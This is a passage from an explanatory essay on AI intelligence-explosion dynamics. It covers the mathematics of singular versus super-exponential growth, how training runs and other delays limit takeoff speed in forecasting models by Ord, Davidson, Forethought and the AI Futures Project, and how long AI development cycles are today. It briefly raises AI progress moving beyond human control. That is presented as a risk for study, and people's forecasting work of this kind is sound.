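A third reader, who worked at OpenAI, gave a lower estimate. He guessed that AI systems exactly as good as his colleagues but a hundred times faster would make progress on the same research about ten times as fast. We would get this result if thinking took up 91% of a research cycle and the rest, such as waiting for experiments, didn't speed up. On those assumptions, even infinitely fast thinkers would make research only eleven times faster. He expected the actual speedup to become much higher as AI systems grew more capable, because he thought better researchers would learn more from the same computing power.

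## Does runaway growth require the cycle time to shrink towards zero?

In several of the smooth equations above, growth reaches infinity on a definite date. In a paper that the research group Forethought published in August 2026, Ord asks whether a loop made of separate cycles could do the same. He concludes that it could, but only if the cycles kept getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If every cycle takes equally long, growth can overtake every exponential but can't reach infinity in a finite time.

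### When a smooth equation reaches infinity

Suppose dA/dt = f(A), where A is capability and f(A) is the speed at which capability rises when it stands at A. A small rise of dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

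Capability reaches infinity at t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise remains finite on every date. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the "blow-up condition", and adds that f(A) must stay above zero throughout, since capability would otherwise stop growing.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same test, which mathematicians know as Osgood's, and solves it for powers. If dA/dt = a × A^p and p is above 1, the singularity comes at:

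t* = A₀^(1−p) ÷ (a × (p − 1))

If the starting level and a are both 1, the wait is one unit of time when p is 2 and ten units when p is 1.1. Doubling a halves the wait. But when p is 1 or less, the integral is infinite however large a is.

With f(A) = A², capability takes half a unit of time to grow from 1 to 2, another quarter to reach 4 and another eighth to reach 8, so infinitely many doublings take one unit in total. With f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, which is ordinary exponential growth.

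Between these two is f(A) = A × log(A), Ord's main example of growth that is super-exponential but not singular. Starting from 2, capability squares itself every 0.69 units, giving 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the times still add up to infinity, because squaring a finite number gives another finite number. Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each of them contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. (Kurzweil had defended the equation in much the same way.)

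One could object that growth is very unlikely to land in such a narrow gap. If f(A) is a power of A, the gap doesn't exist, since every power above 1 gives a singularity. Ord replies that economists assume a power because it is convenient. He still thinks the gap is narrow for smooth equations, because duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of it. He would have treated the gap as a footnote if real feedback loops were smooth.

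### The same loop in steps

Now suppose that capability rises by A² once per cycle:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

Starting from 1, this gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a cycle lasts one unit of time, the smooth version reaches infinity just as the stepwise version finishes its first cycle at 2.

The stepwise version never reaches infinity, because by any given date it has completed a finite number of cycles and each has added a finite amount. This is true whatever the growth formula. For example, if capability A starts at 0 and rises by e^A each cycle, it goes to 1, 3.7, 45 and then about 3 × 10^19, which is still finite. The table compares smooth growth with growth in equal cycles, where n is the number of cycles completed.

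| f(A) | Smooth growth | Growth in equal cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linear | Linear |
| A | Exponential | Exponential |
| A × log(A) | Double exponential | Super-exponential, roughly like n^n |
| A × log(A)² | Singular | Super-exponential, roughly like n^(2n) |
| A² | Singular | Double exponential |
| e^A | Singular | A tower of exponentials that gains a level each cycle |

Only one row in the smooth column is super-exponential without a singularity, compared with four in the other column. This is why Ord thinks super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default once cycles take time.

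### Fitting infinitely many cycles into a finite time

Equal cycles are only one possibility, since AI might also make each cycle shorter. Ord therefore gives every cycle its own generation time, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and proves that capability has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the "Zeno condition", after the philosopher whose runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on.
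- Capability grows without bound as the number of cycles increases. He calls this the "boundlessness condition".

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many cycles won't take it past that ceiling. But if the times add up to, say, two years and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many cycles finish within two years, and capability passes every level in that time.

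A cycle time that shrinks towards zero isn't always enough to produce a singularity. Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that cycle n takes 12/n months. More than 12,000 cycles fit into ten years, but the total time grows without limit as cycles are added, so there is no singularity. If cycle n takes 12/n² months instead, the first four cycles take 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and the total never exceeds 20 months, however many cycles there are.

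If cycles shorten fast enough, capability can grow without limit in a finite time even if each cycle adds only a small, fixed amount. Suppose capability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points per cycle, while each cycle takes half as long as the one before. If the first cycle takes a year, the model has a singularity at month 24. But the twentieth cycle would have to take about a minute, when capability has only tripled. It is hard to imagine AI research working like that.

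Ord gives two examples to show that doing well on one condition can't make up for falling short on the other. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. In the second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, but there is still a singularity.

The second example also shows that capability can grow without bound even when the gain per cycle is always below 1. Each improvement is smaller than the one before, but the gain rises towards 1, which makes unbounded growth possible. If the gain were fixed below 1, the loop would fail the boundlessness condition however short its cycles were.

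Solomonoff's and Moravec's models meet the theorem's condition because each generation of faster chips shortens the time needed to design the next. So the theorem doesn't rule out singular growth, but a modeller who predicts it has to defend the claim that cycle times can keep falling towards zero.

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

Doubling time depends on both the length of a cycle and the size of the improvement it brings, so it can fall towards zero while cycles stay the same length. The table shows this for the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 and so on, with one-year cycles.

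| Year | Capability at the end | Average doubling time during the year | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months | 12 months |
| 6 | about 10^13 | 17 days | 12 months |

In the later rows, the doubling time roughly halves every year. If that continued, it would still be above zero after a century, so the trend does not lead to a singularity, although someone who saw only the third column might expect one. A singularity would require the lengths of successive *doublings* to shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. They would if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, or even if the nth took 1/n² years. These patterns would be very hard to tell apart with noisy data from three or four doublings.

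Returns to research have a similar weakness. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole path to infinity, and faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch. Ord therefore treats returns above the threshold as only limited evidence for an explosion, because they come from a small part of the curve. He would also look at how the returns have been changing, and at how far and how fast cycle times can fall.

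The choice of scale can change the shape of a growth curve, but it has less effect on whether there is a singularity. If capability goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date.

Some popular measures can reach infinity without the others following. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon, like an infinite time between mistakes, would only mean that a system is perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas. We also have no particular reason to expect a faster loop just because AI can do longer tasks.

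### What a floor on cycle time would do

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They might fall a long way, but he expects every cycle to include some step that takes a minimum amount of time. Even in the shortest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold every few seconds, he expects useful changes to run out quickly as long as the underlying model stays the same.

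If cycle times fall and then reach a floor, he thinks an explosion could plausibly go through four phases:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

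This example uses invented numbers to show how the second phase turns into the third. Suppose capability doubles in every cycle, the first cycle takes 12 months, and each later cycle is 20% shorter than the one before. With no minimum cycle time, infinitely many cycles fit into 60 months. The last column adds a minimum of one month.

| Month | Capability without a floor | Capability with a one-month floor |
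|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 48 | 128 | 128 |
| 54 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 58 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| 59 | 262,144 | 32,768 |
| 60 | Infinite | 65,536 |
| 72 | – | about 268 million |

The floor makes no difference until about month 56, when capability has risen 4,096-fold. From then on, capability doubles every month, twelve times as fast as at the start. The singular model is useful only until the floor takes effect, which is more than 90% of the way to its singularity.

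A ceiling on capability could end the growth before the floor on cycle time matters. If capability couldn't rise more than a thousandfold, for example, it would level off while the cycles were still getting shorter, and there would be no machine-speed exponential phase. Ord lists several reasons why progress might stop well short of the limits of intelligence. Neural networks or silicon chips might have limits of their own, there might be no training data for some skills, or the system might become too complex for anyone to keep improving.

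The third phase also depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear once cycle time reached its floor. If each cycle added A², growth would still be super-exponential. A floor on cycle time always rules out a singularity, but it ends the acceleration only if the proportional improvement per cycle has stopped growing. Ord allows for other patterns, and nobody knows which one real AI research would follow.

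### Overlapping cycles and small improvements

One might object that AI development doesn't come in separate steps. Laboratories run many projects at once, so improvements arrive all the time, and a smooth equation might describe total progress well enough.

Overlapping projects doesn't remove the delay, however. Suppose twelve teams each need a year for a project, and they start a month apart. An improvement arrives every month, but the team behind it began work a year earlier, using the AI available then. Overlap makes growth smoother, but each cycle still takes a year.

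We can take this to its limit with a delayed equation, in which progress is perfectly smooth but depends on capability a time T ago:

dA/dt = f(A at time t − T)

Ord notes that a fixed delay rules out a singularity here too. If the delay T is one year, next year's progress depends only on this year's capability, which is finite. If f(A) = A² and capability is 1 until the start, it reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two and 13 after three. With no delay, capability would become infinite after one year.

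Some small improvements, however, might be usable almost at once. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. A singularity is still possible in such a model. Suppose each improvement adds 1 to capability, A, and improvements arrive at an average rate of A² per year. Starting from A = 1, the average wait is one year for the first improvement, a quarter of a year for the second and a ninth of a year for the third. The average waits for all the improvements add up to about 1.64 years, so capability reaches infinity in finite time even though it grows in steps.

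The generation time is how long an improvement takes to start speeding up research after it arrives, not the wait between improvements. The calculation assumes this delay is zero. If every improvement took a year to deploy, there would be no singularity, however small and frequent the improvements were. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* treats such a lag as a separate extension of its model.

In practice the delays would vary, and the result then depends on the shortest ones. Suppose the delays in the equation with f(A) = A² still average one year but follow an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few very long ones. Capability then becomes infinite after about 2.8 years, whereas with a delay of exactly one year it never does. As capability rises, the improvements with the shortest delays produce more and more of the growth, until the slow ones hardly matter. A reactor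 behaves similarly once it is past the prompt critical point.

The smooth model can still hold despite the objection about delays, but only if some improvements take effect almost immediately and keep giving strong returns at every level of capability. Ord's doubts about scaffolds apply here, because the improvements that are quickest to use seem likely to run out first. This is a judgement about AI research, and we can't settle it mathematically.

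### Does the distinction matter before infinity?

Any minimum delay, even one second, removes the singularity from these models. The delay might make no practical difference, because growth could still be enormous before the delay began to limit it.

Suppose capability starts at 1 in both of Ord's contrasting examples. In the first, which has no singularity, capability passes 10^600 after about two units of time. The second has a singularity at about 100.6 units, but its capability has only reached about 70 by time 50. The first stays ahead until an extremely small fraction of a second before the second reaches infinity. For anyone worried about the next few years, the first is therefore far more concerning.

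The sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, ... has no singularity either, but capability still rises more than three-million-fold in five cycles. That takes five months if each cycle lasts a month, and fifty years if each lasts ten years. The length of a cycle therefore matters far more here than whether growth is singular.

Ord acknowledges that his categories depend on what happens as capability or time goes to infinity, and that real growth will stop before then. He hopes they are useful anyway, as such categories often are in other fields. Computer scientists, for example, classify algorithms by how they behave on inputs of unlimited size, although every real input is finite. He was blunter in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview recorded while he was still working on the paper. He said that the exact shape of the curve might not matter if capability levels off not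 far above where it is now, and that it matters a lot whether an exponential doubles every week or every decade.

The distinction therefore matters more the further capability can rise before it levels off. In the earlier example, with returns to research of 1.2, a first doubling that takes one year and a three-month training run, the smooth model's doubling time falls to the length of the training run only after software has become about 4,000 times more efficient. If capability levels off before then, the smooth model might never be badly wrong.

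Ord's result is reassuring only about whether growth becomes infinite. He warns that AI research could reach dangerous speeds without any change in the shape of the curve, and gives the example of a tenfold speed-up. This could be dangerous partly because safety research, or society's ability to respond, might not speed up by the same factor. People would then be less prepared for each generation of AI when it arrived.

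Tom Davidson gives two more reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview, using a smaller speed-up. His rule of thumb is that AI might fit about five years of progress into one year and then level off. Society might then go straight from today's models to ones it would otherwise have met five years later, without learning from the harm done by those in between. A laboratory one year behind the leader could also be five years behind at the old rate of progress, which would encourage racing and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

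Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, summarizes him as thinking that an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and that even without one, the possible speed-ups make AI self-improvement one of the biggest issues in the field. Wiblin thought people might be able to cope with five years of progress in one year. Ord agreed, but said it would depend on where those five years ended. The five years before the interview began before ChatGPT and ended with a technology he considered somewhat manageable, but the next five might take AI beyond human control.

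## How do forecasting models treat training time and other delays?

Forecasting models quantify the feedback loop and simulate it from a starting date. Only some include the delays in the loop, and that choice matters most for the fastest takeoffs.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats takeoff like a journey:

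takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ average speed

He measures the distance from the start of takeoff to its end in *effective compute*, the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Takeoff starts with AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and ends with AI that can perform almost all of them. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the end point needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point. Takeoff then lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year on average, or two years if it grows a hundredfold.

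The takeoff speed comes from a simulation of the economy in which companies spend more on training runs while research improves both software and chips. The model includes a lag between research on better chips and their use, because factories have to make the chips first. This lag slows takeoff only to the extent that takeoff depends on new chips.

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, has a similar structure. Both models split AI research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of them and automating all of them, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They then combine the automated labour and the available computing in an equation of the same family as Jones's. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

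Davidson's model originally gave an arrival date of 2040. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with updated rates gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier. An error in the growth rate can therefore affect a forecast arrival date far more than leaving out a delay of a few months, but such a delay matters a lot when estimating the length of a takeoff that might last less than a year.

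### Forecasts shorter than a training run

Eth and Davidson give an example in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over AI research. If the returns to research, r, are 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Including the first month, infinitely many doublings take about 82 days in total. But the most powerful AI systems take around three months to train, so software in the example reaches infinity before anyone could finish training one new system with the better methods.

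Eth and Davidson describe several ways around this obstacle. Researchers might keep improving AI through scaffolding, prompting and short fine-tuning, or modify parts of an existing model without retraining it. They might also move to a new kind of AI that needs less training. Any of these would shift progress onto the fast path, so they would help only if enough improvements can be made there. Eth and Davidson also note that fine-tuning has become longer and more important for developing new abilities, which would slow part of the fast path.

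They also argue that developers choose how long to train, weighing the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing and how much they expect that price to fall. In a period of very fast progress, a model that took months to train could be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would have a strong reason to train for less time.

More efficient training allows shorter training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson suggest that if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last, run lengths could eventually approach zero. This is possible but not guaranteed. If runs last 60, 45, 37.5 and 33.75 days and the pattern continues, each run is shorter than the last but none falls below 30 days.

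### Research ten times as fast

A fixed training time limits the speed-up from faster research. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the length of a training run at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years. If an 18-month cycle consists of 15 months of research followed by three months of training, and AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shortens to 4.5 months, a fourfold speed-up.

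| Case | Research (months) | Training (months) | Whole cycle (months) | Cycle speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 15 | 3 | 18 | – |
| Research ten times as fast | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 times |
| The same, with training cut to one month | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.2 times |
| The same, with training also ten times as fast | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 10 times |
| Instant research, training unchanged | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 times |

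If training runs take three months, making research ten times as fast makes the whole cycle only four times as fast and raises training's share of it from a sixth to two thirds. After that, shortening the training would be more useful, because even instant research couldn't make the cycle more than six times as fast as it was originally.

An efficiency gain used to shorten a training run can't also be used to train a better model. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. At that pace, fifteen months of research makes training nearly six times as efficient. We can round this to six and suppose that every research phase continues to produce a sixfold gain.

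A developer that keeps its three-month runs gets a model with six times the effective compute after 4.5 months, and another sixfold gain every 4.5 months after that. A rival uses a factor of three from its first sixfold gain to cut the run to one month. Its first new model therefore has only twice the effective compute, but it arrives after 2.5 months. Since its runs are now short, the rival can put each later sixfold gain entirely into better models.

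| Month | Effective compute with three-month runs | Effective compute with one-month runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 7.5 | 6 | 72 |
| 9 | 36 | 72 |
| 10 | 36 | 432 |

The rival is behind for about two weeks and then stays ahead, because the shorter run sets it back only once but helps it in every cycle. The example holds research speed constant, so it leaves out any further speedup from the better models.

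The calculation also assumes that research stops during training. Davidson acknowledges that researchers actually keep working while a model trains. This overlap brings releases closer together but doesn't remove the delay.

### Retraining and acceleration

The example has a single speed-up, whereas a software explosion needs progress to keep getting faster. Davidson therefore asks how many times software must double before the pace of research doubles. If λ is 1, so that extra researchers don't get in each other's way, the answer follows from the Jones equation:

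number of doublings = r ÷ (r − 1)

For an r of 1.25, it is five, which is also Davidson's very rough central guess. He thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. A smaller number means progress accelerates more sharply.

Davidson then adds retraining. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must both double the pace of research and halve the training time. In his central case, five doublings of software make the AI researchers good enough to work at twice the pace. A sixth doubling lets developers train an equally good model with half the computing, and therefore in half the time. Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed from five to six, which takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number from one to two. Davidson concludes that retraining makes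 little difference in the central case but a large difference in the extreme one.

The count of six leaves out the fact that the sixth doubling, which goes into shorter training, uses up good ideas without making the AI researchers more capable. With an r of 1.25 and a λ of 1, the AI workforce is 32 times as productive after six doublings, but improving software by a given percentage takes about 28 times as much work. Research is therefore only about 15% faster than at the start. It takes ten doublings for research to reach twice its original pace. Nine of them make the workforce 512 times as productive, while the work needed for the same percentage improvement grows 256-fold.

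On this fuller count, the pace takes almost twice as long to double, rather than 20% longer. Retraining also doubles the required number in the extreme scenario, so it matters about as much in the central case as in the extreme one.

Ten doublings is probably too many, because that figure assumes that the AI workforce can improve only through more effective training. Better software can also let the same chips run more copies of a model, and a developer keeps that benefit even when it trains for less time. If half of the growth in AI labour came from running models more efficiently, the figure would be 7.5 doublings.

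Davidson's main conclusion still holds after this correction. Retraining doesn't change whether r is above 1, so a loop that would accelerate without retraining still accelerates with it, but more gradually. This depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. A training run consists of many small updates to the model's weights, and some can't start until others finish. Davidson warns that if developers can't do enough of this work in parallel, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

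### Five months or sixteen

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, which produces larger slowdowns. It begins just after developers finish a 100-day training run that used 10^29 calculations and produced an AI that can automate AI research. Software efficiency at first doubles about every month, roughly ten times the pace when he was writing. Half of the computing power then goes into finding better algorithms, and half into training the AI further. In a second version, better algorithms take effect immediately and all the computing power goes into research.

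The table shows the number of months until software becomes infinitely efficient in the model. The values of r are calculated from Davidson's settings, with λ set to 1. He gives no 30-day result for the third row.

| Doublings before the pace of research doubles | Equivalent r | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
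| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have become much shorter by the time it starts or developers find large gains that don't require retraining. He presents the work as a rough research note and isn't very confident in its methods.

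The long initial run slows progress because the AI's ability depends on all the training it has had. Better algorithms make each new day of training more valuable, but the new days take a while to add much to the first hundred. Progress is also slower because half of the computing power goes into training, so the total amount of research takes about 60 days to double at the start instead of 30. This part of the slowdown would remain even if a training run produced its benefits immediately.

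The spreadsheet also assumes that developers keep training the same AI, so none of the earlier training is wasted. Retraining usually means training a new model from scratch, which would lose that earlier progress. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, has made a version of the spreadsheet that assumes each new model starts from scratch.

Davidson attributes the gap between a 20% slowdown and a threefold one to how suddenly automation arrives. His count of doublings assumes that developers have been shortening their runs as AI gradually speeds up their research. In the spreadsheet, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while runs still take 100 days. His explanation fits the finding that shorter initial runs reduce the slowdown. The effect missing from his count probably also accounts for some of the gap, since the fuller count already implies a slowdown of up to a factor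 of two.

A company that had shortened its training runs to prepare for automation would have a faster intelligence explosion than one that had not expected automation. If automation began suddenly, progress over the following months would therefore tend to be slower than it would otherwise have been, though still much faster than progress by human researchers.

### Long delays and strong feedback

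Training is one of the shorter delays in AI development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more chips. It gives each loop a typical delay and a rough probability that the loop would accelerate on its own.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase in effective compute |
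|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, and much less for fine-tuning and similar changes | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | about 65% | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% | about 10^5 times on Earth |

The loops with the longest delays are the most likely to accelerate. Chip production is the clearest case. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time, each doubling takes no longer than the last. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too scarce. In software, researchers have to keep finding new ideas, and it isn't clear that the returns are high enough for growth to accelerate.

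The probabilities rise to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops work together and 90% when all three loops do. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, and Forethought describes them as very rough.

The probability for software relies on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden (2025), who put r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling of software takes a month, λ is 1 and there is no training delay, an r of 3.6 leads to a singularity after about two and a half months. With an r of 0.4, the third doubling takes eight months and the fourth almost two years. The central estimate of 1.2 is lower than every value of r in the retraining table, so that table covers software explosions that are stronger than Davidson and Houlden's central case.

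The delays affect the order of events as well as their speed. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, better software would speed up further research several times before the first new chips arrived. Anyone who wanted the fastest progress would therefore start with fine-tuning and other quick improvements, then move to slower ones as the quick ones ran out. They would also try to shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build factories.

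One of the paper's scenarios begins slowly for this reason. Neither software nor chip design is enough to make progress accelerate, so growth depends on new factories and starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It then speeds up until effective compute doubles in months or less. In another scenario, a rapid software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold improvement, and the slower loops drive growth later.

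The paper also considers a theoretical maximum speed, at which effective training compute would double every day or so, compared with about every three months at the time of writing. AI couldn't keep up that pace with training runs as long as today's, because effective compute would have to double about 90 times during a single three-month run while the AI systems doing the research stayed the same. This maximum matters only if developers can also cut training runs from months to days.

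### What happened when forecasters added the training run

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* left out retraining at first and added it in a later version, so the versions can be compared. The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it improves its *research taste*, the ability to choose research directions and to select and learn from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

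The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from research taste alone. Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment, and progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. This is the same balance that r measures, but with better judgement in place of a larger workforce. Faster coding matters less and less in this stage because the researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

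With one forecaster's settings, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that this would take less than three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% to account for things missing from the model. The second figure rose more, mainly because he expected AI to automate chip research, chip production and much of the economy. Those processes have long delays, so they affect a takeoff of two or three years more than one that is over within a year.

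In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, reported a new version that simulates the training run of the leading AI system, so better software has to go through training before it helps. The group found that takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson's spreadsheets also show a slowdown. The size of the effect appears to differ, but a threefold slowdown in a model that reaches infinity isn't directly comparable with a shift in a range of simulated outcomes.

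One of the group's forecasters made two further adjustments for delays and feedback that the model leaves out. In one, he gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months, because he thought real AI research probably has more sequential steps than the model does. This would reduce a 20% probability of a takeoff shorter than six months to 15%.

His other adjustment makes slow takeoffs faster. The model doesn't include automated hardware research, so he gave each simulation a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years. Leaving out a step can therefore make a model's fastest takeoffs too fast, while leaving out a feedback loop can make its slowest ones too slow.

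Data could be another delay missing from the models. Developers now improve training data by selecting good human work, paying experts, or building practice tasks from software that people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that these sources run out above human level, where AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. The paper predicts that this will slow an explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can already produce data of superhuman quality. The AI Futures model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. One of its forecasters suspects that treating data separately would make the forecast dates slightly later.

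The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. They leave out delays that a government or company might impose on purpose, such as longer safety testing or a limit on computing power. Simulating the training run does, though, make it possible to estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development.

The table compares the models that have a stated delay or a version without one. Their results don't all measure the same thing, so comparing versions of one model is safer than ranking the models by speed.

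| Model | How time enters | Explicit delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Simulated growth of effective compute | Lag before new chips come into use | General AI in 2040 with the original settings, or the late 2020s to early 2030s with newer data |
| Eth and Davidson, example with r = 3 | Length of the first software doubling (one month) | None | Singularity after about 82 days |
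| Davidson's count of doublings | Pace of research and length of training | Training runs that shorten as research speeds up | Pace takes about 20% longer to double, or up to twice as long on the fuller count |
| Davidson's spreadsheets, with r = 1.5 | Software at first doubles about every month | None, or an initial run of 30 or 100 days | Singularity after 5, 10 or 16 months |
| *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* | A typical delay for each loop | Months for training, many months for chips, years for factories | From a rapid software explosion to a start at the 2020–2024 pace |
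| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Simulated growth of research labour, computing and software | No training run for new algorithms | 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | The same | Training run of the leading model | Somewhat slower takeoff, with fewer very fast cases |

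## How long is one cycle of AI development today?

A cycle of AI development runs from one improvement to the next one it helps produce, and its length depends on what is being improved. An AI agent can rewrite part of its own scaffold in minutes, but training a leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years.

### Why release dates are a poor guide

Product launches are easier to date than other parts of AI development. The table lists some launches by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the dates come from its own pages: *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Announcements*. The date for Haiku 5.5 comes from CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. Those for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from *AI Writes Faster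 Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who used Claude.

| Launch date | Model |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

These launches are about ten weeks apart on average, and the real gap is shorter because the list is incomplete. Anthropic works on several models at once, so we can't infer the length of a cycle from the gap between launches. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company was already training another model, Mythos Preview, in February 2026, the month it launched Opus 4.6.

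Fable 5.2 came out at most ten weeks after Fable 5.1, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) as June 2026. At least 18 weeks therefore passed between the cutoff and the launch, and the research behind the model probably began before the cutoff.

Two launches can also come from one model, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards. A lab can train one pretrained model further in several ways and release each version separately, so a new version number doesn't always mean a new pretraining run.

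In-house use has the opposite effect, because a model can start helping before its launch. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a team of agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 had already moved an important live service from one programming language to another. If researchers had similar access, the model could have sped up their work before launch too. The generation time can therefore be longer than the gap between releases if projects overlap, or shorter if researchers use unfinished models.

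### Scaffolds and single experiments

When an agent rewrites its scaffold, it also has to test whether the new version works better. If the test consists of 50 one-hour tasks, running them one after another takes about two days, and running them all at once still takes an hour.

Tests take longer when the tasks are harder. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, about 1,000 agents took up to 30 hours to rewrite a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Testing a scaffold on a project of that size might take a day, even if an AI had written the scaffold in seconds. As agents become capable of longer tasks, the tests needed to distinguish a good scaffold from a slightly better one will probably get longer too.

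AI researchers often test an idea by training a model. Epoch AI lists training times for many published models. Among image models, U-Net took about ten hours to train in 2015, and ResNet-200 took three weeks in 2016. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took three and a half days in 2017.

Computers have become much more powerful since then. By Epoch's figures, the system that trained xAI's Grok 3 did about as much calculation every sixth of a second as the entire Transformer training run. Researchers can use that power to finish experiments sooner or to run larger ones. They need some large experiments because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. AI can speed up planning, coding and analysis, but computing power still limits how fast the training run can finish.

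### Reinforcement learning

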